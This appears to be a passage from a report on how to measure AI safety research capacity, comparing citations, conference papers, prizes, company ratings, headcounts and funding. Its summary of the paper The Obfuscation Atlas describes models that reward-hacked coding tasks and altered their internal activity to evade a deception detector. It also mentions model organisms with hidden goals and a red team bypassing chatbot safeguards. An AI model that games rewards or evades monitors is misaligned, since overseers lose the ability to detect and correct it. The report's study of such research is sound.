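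Benchmarks and surveys also attract citations easily. Everyone who tests a model on a benchmark has a reason to cite it, and a survey lets authors cite one paper instead of twenty. Both are useful, but a heavily cited benchmark is poor evidence that its makers could, for instance, find out why a model had deceived its users. Ren and colleagues also found that some popular safety benchmarks largely track general capability.

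A paper's citations also depend on the size of its audience. Safety and ethics researchers mostly coauthor papers within their own field, so a good paper on a small topic, such as controlling untrusted models, has few potential citers. In a broad count, it is counted alongside papers on fairness and adversarial attacks, which have many more potential citers.

### What citations are still good for

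The best argument for citations is that they combine thousands of judgements by people who know the subject, most of whom have no stake in how a country or company ranks. They are harder to inflate than publication counts, because a group can decide to publish more papers but can't make strangers cite them. They may also give early warning of a country's progress. ASPI's *Could've seen it coming* argues that highly cited research had revealed China's strength in AI before its companies' success surprised the rest of the world. This is only modest evidence that citations can predict such success, because ASPI's tracker puts China ahead in nearly every technology and so would seem to have predicted almost any Chinese breakthrough.

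Citations work best for comparing groups in the same country that study the same topic, because home bias and foreign discounts should affect them about equally. About 25% of Tsinghua's safety articles are top-cited, compared with 17% for the Chinese Academy of Sciences. That is reasonable evidence that Tsinghua's work is more influential, provided the two institutions study similar parts of safety.

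Citation counts can help a funder find researchers. A funder interested in deception in language models could list the most cited papers on that topic from 2023 and 2024, see who wrote them, and read the papers before judging their quality. This would miss newcomers and people who publish only on company websites, but it would quickly find many established researchers.

An analyst comparing American and Chinese groups could count only citations from other countries. This would remove home bias from both sides, but it would probably still favour the American groups somewhat, because Wu and colleagues found that researchers elsewhere prefer to cite American work.

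## Conference papers, prizes and expert ratings

Another way to judge research is to ask other researchers, who can usually give their verdicts before citations accumulate. In machine learning, most of this judging happens at conferences, which carry more weight than journals. Roytburg and Miller's study included ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems) because they are central to AI research.

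### How the conferences choose papers

Authors submit a full paper, and several researchers who know the subject read and score it without seeing the authors' names. A more senior researcher, called an area chair, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and the programme chairs decide the final list. The three conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. Hiding the names should weaken the home bias that affects citations, although some reviewers will already have seen the preprint online.

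Acceptance means that a handful of reviewers found a paper sound, new and interesting enough to present. It doesn't rank the accepted papers, except that the organisers pick a small share for talks and the rest become posters. Counting accepted papers also misses work that researchers never submit, or that they present at a workshop instead, which is a small meeting on one topic alongside the main conference. NeurIPS (2026) accepted 102 workshops for December, and new safety topics often appear in workshops first.

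### Growth since 2019

The conference tracker mentioned earlier covers the 55,794 papers that the three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, excluding NeurIPS 2026, which takes place in December. Its team used a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, to sort the papers by title and abstract into four classes: frontier safety and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. The model classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2% of the total, as safety papers.

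| Year | Safety share | Safety papers | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold while the conferences grew 4.4-fold, so safety's share of their papers grew 25-fold. Silva and Oduro found a similar rise at their ten conferences. Both teams used DeepSeek models and similar classes, so they may have made some of the same mistakes, but a rise this steep is hard to explain by misclassification.

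The table understates growth in the last year because it compares three conferences in 2025 with two in 2026. Silva and Oduro count 7,033 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML in 2025. The tracker's team says that safety's share is similar at all three conferences, so about 430 of those papers were probably about safety. On that estimate, the number of safety papers at ICLR and ICML more than doubled from 2025 to 2026. If NeurIPS accepts as many papers as it did in 2025 and safety has the same 8.3% share there, the 2026 total for all three conferences will be about 1,440.

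The 111-fold increase does not mean that research capacity grew by as much. Safety's share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024, probably because papers written after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 were then reaching the conferences in large numbers. As in Concordia's count of Chinese papers, some of the growth probably came from researchers who had switched to language models from related work. A person or model that sees only a title and abstract is also more likely to call a paper safety research if it is presented that way, and researchers have more reason to present their work as safety research now that the subject is popular.

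### What the papers study

The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

| Subject | Papers | Subject | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Scheming and deception | 34 |
| Alignment training | 457 | Agent foundations | 27 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Policy and governance | 26 |
| Red-teaming | 286 | Control | 9 |
| Safeguards | 199 | Strategy and forecasting | 8 |
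| Scalable oversight | 164 | Model organisms | 5 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | 55 | Biological risk | 3 |
| Monitoring | 53 | AI welfare | 2 |
| Multi-agent safety | 45 | | |

The four largest subjects make up 73% of the papers. Adversarial robustness was the largest from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Scheming and deception, control, model organisms, biological risk and tests for dangerous capabilities together account for 106 papers, less than 5%.

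Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw, such as a hidden goal, to study it or check whether an auditing method finds it. Only five papers in eight years fall under this heading, which is surely an undercount, because the model that sorted the papers could assign only one subject to each. A paper about training a model to hide a goal and then finding that goal by examining the model's internal activity might well be listed under interpretability. Even so, a funder looking for people who can build model organisms would get little help from these conferences and would do better to look at preprints, workshops and company posts.

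The conferences may have few papers on control for a similar reason. Control is the study of how to use a model safely even if it is trying to cause harm. The subject is young, and few researchers are available to submit or review papers on it. The count of nine reflects how new the subject is at these conferences more than how many people can do the work.

### Who gets the credit

The tracker's team looked for the organisations behind the papers by searching first pages and acknowledgements for names from a chosen list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and selected the organisation that seemed to have led the work. This measure produced the ranking given earlier, with the MATS fellowship on 48 papers, Mila 46 and Google DeepMind 42.

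Companies rank highest if every organisation is credited with each paper that has at least one of its people as an author. Google DeepMind has 107 papers, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51. DeepMind researchers led about two in five of the papers they worked on. This ranking is closer to a measure of participation, while a ranking by papers led is closer to a measure of leadership, much as with full and fractional counting of countries.

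The team admits that its rule for deciding which organisation led a paper is uneven. A company counts as the leader only if its own researchers led the paper, so a single DeepMind co-author on a university paper isn't enough. The team was deliberately looser with other organisations, so Mila received credit for some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored. The team says that DeepMind's and Anthropic's shares would increase significantly if they got credit for such papers too.

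Fellowships get the most generous treatment, because a fellowship can count as a paper's leader even if it appears only in the acknowledgements. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a rating of AI companies, researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all mentor MATS fellows. So a fellow's paper can count for MATS even if an Anthropic researcher supervised the fellow. That is reasonable enough, because MATS found the fellow and matched them with the supervisor. But MATS could produce much less if the companies withdrew their mentors, and its fellows move on when they finish. Its 48 papers are better evidence that it can train researchers than that it could take on a research project next year.

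#### Papers from outside the safety organisations

Most of the recent growth has come from researchers with no link to any organisation or funder on the team's list. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text the team could retrieve had one, or 16%. The team estimates that it missed about a tenth of affiliations, but correcting for this would raise the share to only 17% or 18%.

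This could mean that far more people can do safety research than a list of safety organisations suggests. A government that invited only well-known groups to apply for grants would miss the researchers who wrote some 800 papers in a single year. But many of these papers may have little to do with the most serious risks. The team wanted to score each paper's relevance to existential risk but decided against it, because language models score this poorly and people disagree about it. The team did have the model score how central safety is to each paper, on a seven-point scale, and the data are public. Comparing the scores of papers with and without a link to a listed organisation would be an easy first check.

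The acknowledgements also show how much the field's dedicated organisations depend on one donor. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, appears in 120 papers. The next most frequently named philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, in 10 papers, and the Future of Life Institute, in 8.

### Which countries the papers come from

No one seems to have broken down the safety papers at these conferences by country. The available breakdowns cover papers on all subjects, and they differ on which country leads.

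Ling, in *‘Basically a Chinese racket’*, reported computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy's analysis of more than 5,000 papers from ICLR 2026. Among the 50 institutions with the most papers, mainland China had about 44% of the total and the United States about 32%. Tsinghua University had 332 papers, roughly twice as many as Stanford, Carnegie Mellon or MIT. But in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025*, Sallan (2026) ranked the United States first and China second at the previous year's conference.

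China may have overtaken the United States that year, but the two analyses also used different data. Lopushanskyy took affiliations from the papers themselves, where some authors name only a department, which makes the country hard to identify. Counting only the top 50 institutions may also favour China if its research is concentrated in a few large universities, as its safety research is. Sallan used Scopus, a commercial database with more consistent addresses, but it held only 504 of the 3,703 papers accepted at ICLR 2025, so his ranking covers about one in seven.

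The United States does better among the papers that reviewers liked most. If the figures in SuanNi's *Tsinghua Tops ICLR 2026; Chinese Universities Claim Top Five* are right, American institutions gave 222 talks at ICLR 2026 and Chinese institutions gave 158, although the Chinese institutions had many more papers overall. The overall paper totals must count some papers more than once, because the Chinese and American totals add up to far more than the conference accepted.

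In *From Beijing to San Francisco*, Praas, Spanz and colleagues (2025) analysed every paper accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and found that Beijing, Shanghai and San Francisco had become the main centres. They also noticed that many leading authors hold both a university post and a job at an AI company, which complicates any ranking of organisations.

In ETO's data, safety's share of AI articles is three times as high in the United States as in China. If the same were true at ICLR 2026, the United States would have about twice as many safety papers as China among the top 50 institutions, even with fewer papers in total. This rough guess is shaky, because ETO defines safety broadly and its data end in 2024. Lopushanskyy's affiliation data and the tracker's list of safety papers are both public, so anyone could match them by title to get an actual count for one conference.

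### Prizes

Each conference gives awards to a few of its accepted papers. *Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) describes how ICML chose its winners. The programme chairs used reviewers' scores and area chairs' nominations to pick 53 candidates covering all eight subject areas, then cut the list to 22. A committee of 11 read anonymised copies and chose two outstanding papers and five honourable mentions.

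*The Obfuscation Atlas*, an alignment paper by Mohammad Taufeeque, Stefan Heimersheim, Adam Gleave and Chris Cundy, received one of the honourable mentions. They trained language models on coding tasks that could be rewarded for cheating, and penalised the models when a detector that reads their internal activity found signs of deception. Some models went on deceiving openly, while others changed their internal activity or their behaviour in ways that got past the detector. A strong penalty worked if training also kept the model close to its original behaviour. The paper could also reasonably go under interpretability, monitoring, or scheming and deception, so choosing a single subject for each paper can noticeably affect the smaller categories.

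ICML has a separate award for position papers, which argue for a view. In 2026 it went to Sarah Ball and Phil Hackemann for *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*. The paper argues that authorities could misuse techniques for aligning models with human values. Whether this counts as a prize for safety research depends on how one defines safety research. The announcement names the winners but not their employers, so anyone counting prizes by country has to look up where each author works.

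ICLR gave fewer awards in 2026. Kamath, Artzi and colleagues explain in *Announcing the ICLR 2026 Outstanding Papers* that 12 committee members each considered three of the 36 candidates, and that seven members put none forward. The committee recognised three papers, none on safety in the narrow sense. One might count under ETO's broad definition, as it showed that language models become less reliable when a user gives vague instructions over several turns of conversation. Committee members could see who had written the papers. One suggested hiding the names partway through, but the committee thought this would be difficult to enforce.

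NeurIPS named four best papers and three runners-up in 2025. According to Praas and colleagues, researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team, Princeton and the University of Washington led three of the best papers. These awards cover all of machine learning, so winning one doesn't mean an institution has a strong safety group.

#### Why prizes are a poor guide

Prizes are too rare to be a good way to compare countries. In their latest rounds, the three conferences gave awards to 17 papers, excluding position papers and awards for old work. If safety papers won in proportion to their 8.3% share of accepted papers, they would win about 1.4 of these awards a year. A country that wrote a fifth of all safety papers would then win one about every three and a half years. It could go a decade with none, or win two in one year, without any change in its research capacity.

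The selection criteria add another difficulty. ICML's chairs looked for interest "beyond a niche subcommunity", which is sensible for a general conference but puts a subject like control at a disadvantage. They also wanted a variety of topics, which might help control. Kamath and colleagues call their selection "inherently subjective" and say that some of the best research is controversial among experts in its area.

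Other prizes come much too late. ICML's Test of Time award for 2026 went to a 2016 paper on a faster way to train systems by trial and error. The organisers shortlisted eight papers using citations and scholarly reputation, so the award shares some of the biases of citation counts. Safety papers from 2026 won't be eligible until 2036, and very few older ones will be eligible before then, since the tracker found only nine across all three conferences in 2019.

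The most famous prizes held by people in AI safety were usually awarded for other work. Andrew Yao won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, in 2000 for work on the theory of computation. Elmgren and colleagues write that he "lends scientific credibility" to China's safety network, which in 2025 had no dedicated staff or budget. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by experts from many countries, lists him as a senior adviser together with Geoffrey Hinton, who won his Turing Award and Nobel Prize for work on neural networks. Such people can get a minister's attention, which helps a young field a great deal. But their prizes are not evidence that China or Canada has a team able to test a new model for deception.

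### Expert ratings

An analyst can also ask experts to grade each organisation. The best-known example for AI companies is the index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The latest edition, published in July 2026, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

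#### Who grades, and on what evidence

The institute chose seven reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. Five are professors who work on AI: Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Sharon Li, Tegan Maharaj and Yi Zeng. The other two are Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford, and Sneha Revanur, who runs Encode, a group that campaigns for AI regulation. Each reviewer graded the areas they knew, from A to F, and chose how to weight the indicators within each area. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades for each area, then averaged the six areas. It keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or a split between an A and an F.

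The people behind different indicators overlap. Li was a programme chair of ICML 2026, so she helped choose the shortlist for its awards, and she won outstanding paper awards at ICLR and NeurIPS in 2022. Krueger and Maharaj are members of Mila, which ranks second in the tracker. This does not suggest that they graded unfairly, but agreement between conference results, prizes and ratings is weaker evidence than it would be if the judges were unconnected.

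The reviewers worked mainly from public documents available by June 3, 2026, such as research papers, safety frameworks and news reports. The institute also sent each company 35 questions. The five companies that answered have the highest overall scores, and the four that didn't (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the lowest. More responsible companies may be more willing to answer, but answering also gives the reviewers more to credit, and filling in the survey is itself one of the 37 indicators. The Chinese company Z.ai, for example, told the institute that it monitors its models during internal use, although the institute had found no public plan for this. Z.ai scored 0.88, just ahead of Alibaba Cloud at 0.87.

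The institute acknowledges the wider problem, which is that companies decide what to disclose and reviewers can't easily tell poor practice from poor transparency.

#### Whether research counts separately

Research is graded as one of four indicators under existential safety rather than separately. The other three are a company's strategy for extreme risks, its internal monitoring and its support for outside researchers. If a reviewer weighted all four equally, research would make up a quarter of one area out of six, or about 4% of the overall score.

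The institute shows the reviewers how much relevant research each company has published, using a list that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman started and the institute extended to May 2026. The list covers work that could plausibly help prevent large-scale harm from misalignment or misuse. It leaves out research on capabilities and hallucinations, as well as the reports companies publish with new models.

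| Company | Research items, 2023 to May 2026 | Existential safety grade | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | D+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 40 | D | C |
| OpenAI | 28 | D+ | C |
| Meta | 9 | F | D+ |
| Alibaba Cloud | 4 | F | D− |
| Z.ai | 0 | F | D− |
| xAI | 0 | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 0 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0 | F | F |

The grades don't reflect most of the differences in research. Anthropic and OpenAI both get a D+ for existential safety, although Anthropic has 18 more items on the list. Google DeepMind has 12 more items than OpenAI but a lower grade. Meta gets an F, as do four companies with no listed research. Research does affect the grades somewhat, since the institute says the top three scored above the rest because of their research records and their support for outside researchers. But the reviewers mainly assessed whether the companies have a credible plan for controlling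 very powerful AI, and they concluded that none does.

Some reviewers also doubted the research itself. One argued that interpretability is inadequate as a main safety strategy because detecting a problem doesn't prevent it. Interpretability is the largest subject in the conference tracker, so a company could do very well there with work that this reviewer would give little credit. A company can therefore get a low grade because a reviewer doubts that its research is useful, as well as because the reviewer thinks the research is done poorly.

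Most of the index concerns company conduct. Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the reviewers criticised Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening earlier promises to pause development. Dropping such a promise matters a great deal for whether to trust a company, but it does not change what work its safety researchers can do. Other indicators cover military contracts, whistleblower protection, and whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. A company could therefore double its safety staff and still get a lower grade than the year before.

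The institute's list of research is more useful for measuring capacity than its grades, but it doesn't establish how the companies rank either. Anthropic comes first on the list and Google DeepMind second, while DeepMind has twice as many conference papers as Anthropic in the tracker. The tracker starts in 2019 and counts every paper with a company co-author, including those that university researchers led, so a company that helps with many outside projects will look better there. Stein-Perlman and the institute chose work that seemed relevant to extreme risks, whether or not it appeared at a conference, so a company that publishes mainly on its own website will look better on their list.

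Experts could rate research capacity more directly by reading a sample of each group's recent work, with the names removed where possible, as at ICML. They could grade the work's quality separately from the company's promises and policies, then say which of the 17 subjects each group could take on. This would take many more hours than grading from a summary of the evidence, and reviewers would easily recognise some groups from the models they used.

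## Counts of researchers, funding and computing power

Counts of people, money and computing power are more current than counts of papers, citations or prizes. But most are rough estimates, and they differ widely in whom they include.

### How many people work on AI safety

The usual starting point is an estimate that Stephen McAleese posted on two online forums in 2025. He estimated that the field had about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs) in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy, governance and advocacy. Two people who each spend half their time on safety count as one FTE. His estimate for 2022 was about 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

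McAleese listed every safety organisation he could find using web searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool. He then looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and released work, and made what he called an intuitive guess at its number of full-time equivalents (FTEs). One version of the technical list has 70 organisations and research groups, with 620 FTEs at those still active. The accompanying non-technical list has 45 organisations and 489 FTEs.

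For AI companies, he tried to count only teams that work full time on technical safety or interpretability. He estimated 40 FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta, together about 15% of the technical total. He based these estimates partly on the companies' research agendas and publications. A company that publishes little will therefore tend to look small in both his headcount and a paper count, so agreement between the two is weak evidence that either is right.

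The rise from 300 to 600 overstates the growth in technical staff, because some organisations that McAleese added in 2025 already existed in 2022. One reader noticed that McAleese now estimated more than 100 technical researchers for 2016, when his earlier model had estimated fewer than 50. The reader suggested that if McAleese's lists are still missing people, as the earlier ones were, the true number may be 50% to 100% higher than the current count, which would mean 930 to 1,240 technical FTEs instead of 620.

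McAleese's growth curve shows technical FTEs rising by 21% a year, but it is based on the assumption that every organisation has always had its present number of staff, so it includes 30 safety researchers at DeepMind in 2010. This inflates the early counts and probably makes growth look too slow.

He does not seem to have published a 2026 edition. Growth of 21% would give about 750 technical FTEs by now, but 2026 has been an unusual year, with Coefficient Giving alone expecting to commit nearly three times as much money as in 2025.

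### Errors in the list and gaps around it

Several readers corrected McAleese's figures. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical FTEs, not the 10 listed. Someone at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of its 25 listed FTEs worked on governing the most powerful AI. A third reader put DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and a fourth noticed that Apart Research was listed twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

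These corrections nearly cancel out. CHAI gains 8 FTEs and DeepMind gains 10, while the Cambridge centre loses about 19 and Apart loses 10 if its smaller entry is removed. The combined total falls by about 11 FTEs, or 1%.

Missing groups matter far more, especially for comparing countries. The CHAI researcher pointed out that the technical list left out many Chinese groups. Its only obvious Chinese entry is Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 FTEs, whereas Concordia AI identified 28 key groups in 2026. If each of those had five FTEs, China would have 140, and its share of the technical total would rise from under 2% to almost 19%. The non-technical list overcounts at least one Chinese group. It lists 10 FTEs for the China AI Safety and Development Association, although Elmgren and colleagues found that the association had no dedicated staff in 2025.

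Country totals also depend on which country each organisation is assigned to. The British government's institute and DeepMind together account for 80 of the 620 technical FTEs. DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so sorting by owner would move 30 of those 80 to the United States.

The CHAI researcher mainly objected that McAleese had left out academics who work on safety but don't belong to a group that calls itself an AI safety group. McAleese agreed that he had counted people at AI safety organisations. Conference papers suggest that he left out many of these academics. Safety papers at the three main machine-learning conferences rose about 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, while his estimate of the number of technical safety researchers only doubled, and most of the recent papers came from authors with no link to a known safety organisation.

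Nobody knows how many such academics there are or how much of their time they spend on safety. The numbers of them that the table adds to McAleese's total of 1,100 full-time equivalents are invented.

| Academics added | 10% of their time on safety | 25% of their time | 50% of their time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,150 | 1,225 | 1,350 |
| 2,000 | 1,300 | 1,600 | 2,100 |
| 5,000 | 1,600 | 2,350 | 3,600 |

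The total could more than triple without any change to the organisations already listed. The table also shows how much a count of people can differ from a count of FTEs. Adding 5,000 academics who each spend a tenth of their time on safety raises the number of people from roughly 1,100 to 6,100, but the number of FTEs only to 1,600. *Safety Research & Resources*, an online overview of the field, cites an estimate by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including those at companies and universities. That is compatible with 1,100 FTEs if many of those people work on safety part time.

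How much capacity an academic who works on AI safety part-time adds depends on how soon their help is needed. A government dealing with an emergency would get little help from someone who is busy teaching that week. A funder with a five-year programme might value the same person highly, because a grant could pay for others to cover their teaching and raise their research time from 0.1 to 1 full-time equivalent (FTE).

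### Staff and budgets of government institutes

Published staff counts for Britain's AI Security Institute range from 75 to more than 100, although government institutes ought to be easier to count because they have payrolls and public budgets. McAleese gave it 50 technical FTEs and 25 in governance. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) put it at roughly 100 employees in May. The institute itself reports more than 100 technical staff, plus policy, operations and strategy teams. Its own figure is probably the best guide to its present size, but "technical staff" could include engineers who build testing software as well as researchers.

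The British institute's annual funding is £66 million, or about $88 million. That is roughly nine times the $10 million or so that The New York Times reported its American counterpart would receive this year. The newspaper also reported that £360 million of government money backs the British institute, which is 48 times the American figure at the newspaper's exchange rate. But given the institute's annual funding, the £360 million must cover several years, so it isn't comparable with a single year of American funding.

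The American centre began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. IFP, an American think tank, calculates that it had about $15 million available for 2026, because it could also draw on a $10 million loan spread over two years. That narrows Britain's funding lead to about six to one.

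IFP also estimated what the centre would need, assuming that an employee costs about $350,000 a year, including pay and the agency's own running costs. It adds 10% for other overheads, bringing the total to $385,000, and then 18% of that total for contractors and computing, bringing it to about $454,000. Dividing each proposed budget by this final figure gives a rough staff size.

| Annual budget | Where the figure comes from | Staff it could support |
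|---|---|---|
| $10 million | Money from Congress for 2026 | 22 |
| $15 million | The same, with the loan | 33 |
| $20 million | Bill before the House | 44 |
| $27 million | President's request for 2027 | 59 |
| $84 million | IFP's estimate for all the centre's tasks | 185 |
| $100 million | Estimate by the bill's sponsor | 220 |

The sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, gave his estimate at a hearing, which FedScoop described in July in *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said at the same hearing that the government struggles to hire people who can test AI models, because they can easily earn more at companies.

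A steady budget can also hide a loss of capacity. Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of three successive years. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired in April, his replacement resigned after a few months, and other staff have left. The head of its parent institute now also runs the centre. It will probably produce less research with $10 million than it did two years ago.

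Staff figures for other governments are less complete. McAleese counts 50 full-time-equivalent staff at the European AI Office, all in governance. Many of the office's staff administer the EU's AI law, which takes expertise but is not research. Japan and Singapore have institutes similar to Britain's, but McAleese's lists omit both, so the two countries' official safety staff count as zero. China's safety bodies share some staff, so adding up their figures would overstate the total.

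### Safety staff at AI companies

Most figures for companies come from outsiders. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, a Bloomberg column from March, Olson (2026) made what she called a rough estimate and concluded that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a second-hand summary, she counted about 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4% of their more than 11,000 employees. Mentat also gives reported team sizes of about 200 people at OpenAI and two or three at xAI.

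The figure of 200 for OpenAI is 13 times McAleese's 15, or eight times his total if the 10 governance FTEs he listed separately are included. The company may have hired in the six months between the two estimates, but hiring alone could hardly explain such a large gap. McAleese set out to count people on teams that do technical research full time. Mentat criticises the column for leaving "safety role" undefined, and points out that alignment research, red-teaming, policy, and trust and safety are different jobs. Trust and safety teams mostly deal with harmful uses of a product, such as scams, and few of their members could take on a project about deceptive models.

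The definition determines how serious a departure looks. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026) reported that OpenAI dismissed the three in October. They are 20% of McAleese's 15 but only 1.5% of 200. The three said the dismissals could discourage colleagues from raising concerns and working with independent experts. If they are right, the company lost more capacity than either percentage suggests.

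Company headcounts also date quickly. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, cited a former researcher's claim that nearly half of the company's AGI safety staff had left by that August. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.)

The share of staff who work on safety is an even worse measure of capacity than the number of safety researchers, because it can fall simply when the rest of the company grows. Suppose a company has 4,000 employees, including 200 safety researchers. If it doubles in size but keeps the same 200, their share falls from 5% to 2.5%, although they can do as much research as before. OpenAI reportedly planned to almost double its headcount in 2026 (Tetley, 2026, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says*).

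Much of the recent hiring has been in sales. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, found that sales and related jobs grew from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's open roles in a year, and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. A low share of safety staff still shows something about a company's priorities, which was Olson's point. But assessing what the safety team can do requires the number of researchers and a list of their jobs.

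### Trainees and established researchers

Fellowships now produce more people each year than the field employed in 2025. An essay on the field's labour market projected 2,000 to 2,500 graduates from research fellowships in 2026 and estimated that policy fellowships produce several hundred a year. Counting every research fellow as a researcher would roughly triple McAleese's total, but it is more sensible to count the time they work. If the average fellowship takes three months of full-time work, the 2026 research fellows will do the work of 500 to 625 full-time equivalents while they train.

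How much training programmes add to research capacity after they end depends on how many participants stay in the field. MATS, a research training programme, reports that 80% of those who took part before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded organisations in the field. MATS is prestigious and selective, so these rates may be lower for other programmes, especially short or remote ones. The total across programmes may also count some people twice, since a fellow can finish one programme and start another.

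Even if most fellows stayed in the field, they would not add research capacity straight away, because junior researchers need supervision. If 80% of 2,000 fellows looked for research jobs and each senior researcher could supervise four of them, the field would need 400 supervisors with no other juniors to look after. McAleese counted only about 620 technical FTEs across all levels of seniority.

This shortage helps explain why organisations turn away promising applicants. Hiring managers told a MATS interviewer that they look for people who can contribute without much guidance. The labour-market essay adds that research managers, who keep other people's projects on course, are particularly hard to find, although they don't need to be great researchers. A country with 50 fellows and ten supervisors with time to spare could soon expand its research much more than a country with 500 fellows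 and ten supervisors who are already busy.

Age and job titles are poor ways to tell the two groups apart. The New York Times reported that Xander Davies, who is 25, leads the British institute's red team, which got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A better test is whether someone has chosen a research question and led other people in answering it. Concordia's rule for Chinese groups, which is based on repeated appearances among a paper's last authors, is an imperfect version of this test.

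Safety research could also recruit from the wider pool of AI researchers. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found in September that the United States and China were extending their lead in producing and attracting top AI researchers, while the rest of Asia was rising and Europe was faltering. Few of these researchers work on safety, so the finding mainly helps show where safety research could expand quickly if a government or company decided to fund it.

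### Money, computing power and access

McAleese's list shows five FTEs each for a student team at Harvard and Meta's new group on superintelligence alignment and safety. The two are unlikely to have the same research capacity. Even if their members were equally skilled, Meta's group could have far more computing power and closer access to the company's models.

Pay affects how much research capacity a budget buys. The British institute pays staff below senior leadership up to £145,000 a year, and many of its staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. At IFP's figure of $350,000 a year, a million dollars buys nearly three years of a technical employee's time in the American government, but perhaps only a few months of a top researcher's time at a company. Comparing safety budgets without adjusting for pay would therefore overstate companies' capacity relative to governments'.

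Grant totals are also hard to convert into numbers of researchers. Paying for 1,100 FTEs at IFP's rate would cost about $385 million a year. At the same rate, the $1 billion or more that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would pay for about 2,900. The field will not gain that many researchers this year, because grants can run for several years, some of the money goes on computing, and suitable people are scarce. Grant totals can also include the same money twice. For instance, OpenAI's £5.6 million for the British Alignment Project could appear under both company spending and government programmes.

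Computing power limits which experiments a group can run. For example, a team of 20 researchers with $200,000 of computing per person each year has $4 million in total, enough for eight experiments that each cost $500,000 and train a large model. An equally good team of the same size with $10,000 per person has $200,000 in total, which isn't enough for one. The second team might still do excellent work on theory or small models, so the gap matters most for research that depends on training large models.

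Published computing figures are rarely comparable across countries and companies. The AI Security Institute has priority access to more than £1.5 billion of computing in national programmes, but that figure is the value of machines it shares with other users, so it can't be compared with an annual budget. IFP's $84 million plan for the American centre sets aside 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or about $5.7 million a year. A useful comparison would use the hours of processor time that each group's researchers actually received.

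Access to models is even harder to tabulate. In April the British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing, and it released findings six days after the announcement. Without that access, the institute would have had the same staff and budget but couldn't have done the testing. IFP notes that the US cybersecurity agency still lacked the model weeks after its release.

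It is unclear how much access the British institute has. It says that it has privileged access to companies' "development approaches", while The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how companies train their top models. Both could be true if companies describe their methods in general terms but withhold the details. Those details matter for research on misalignment, because researchers can show that a model deceives people just by questioning it, but have a better chance of finding out why if they also know how the company trained it.

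### AI systems as research labour

Headcounts also leave out research led by AI models. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude worked under human supervision, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If people led the same amount of work in both months, the company's total work would have grown by about 35%, and a staff count would not show that growth.

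OpenAI reported in November that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. Over 250 working days, that comes to $600,000 a year, well above the full cost of an American government researcher in IFP's model. At that rate, 17 researchers would use $10.2 million of AI a year, more than the American centre's $10 million from Congress. OpenAI pays less than list price to run its own models, so its true costs are lower, but a university would have to buy access to match OpenAI researchers' use.

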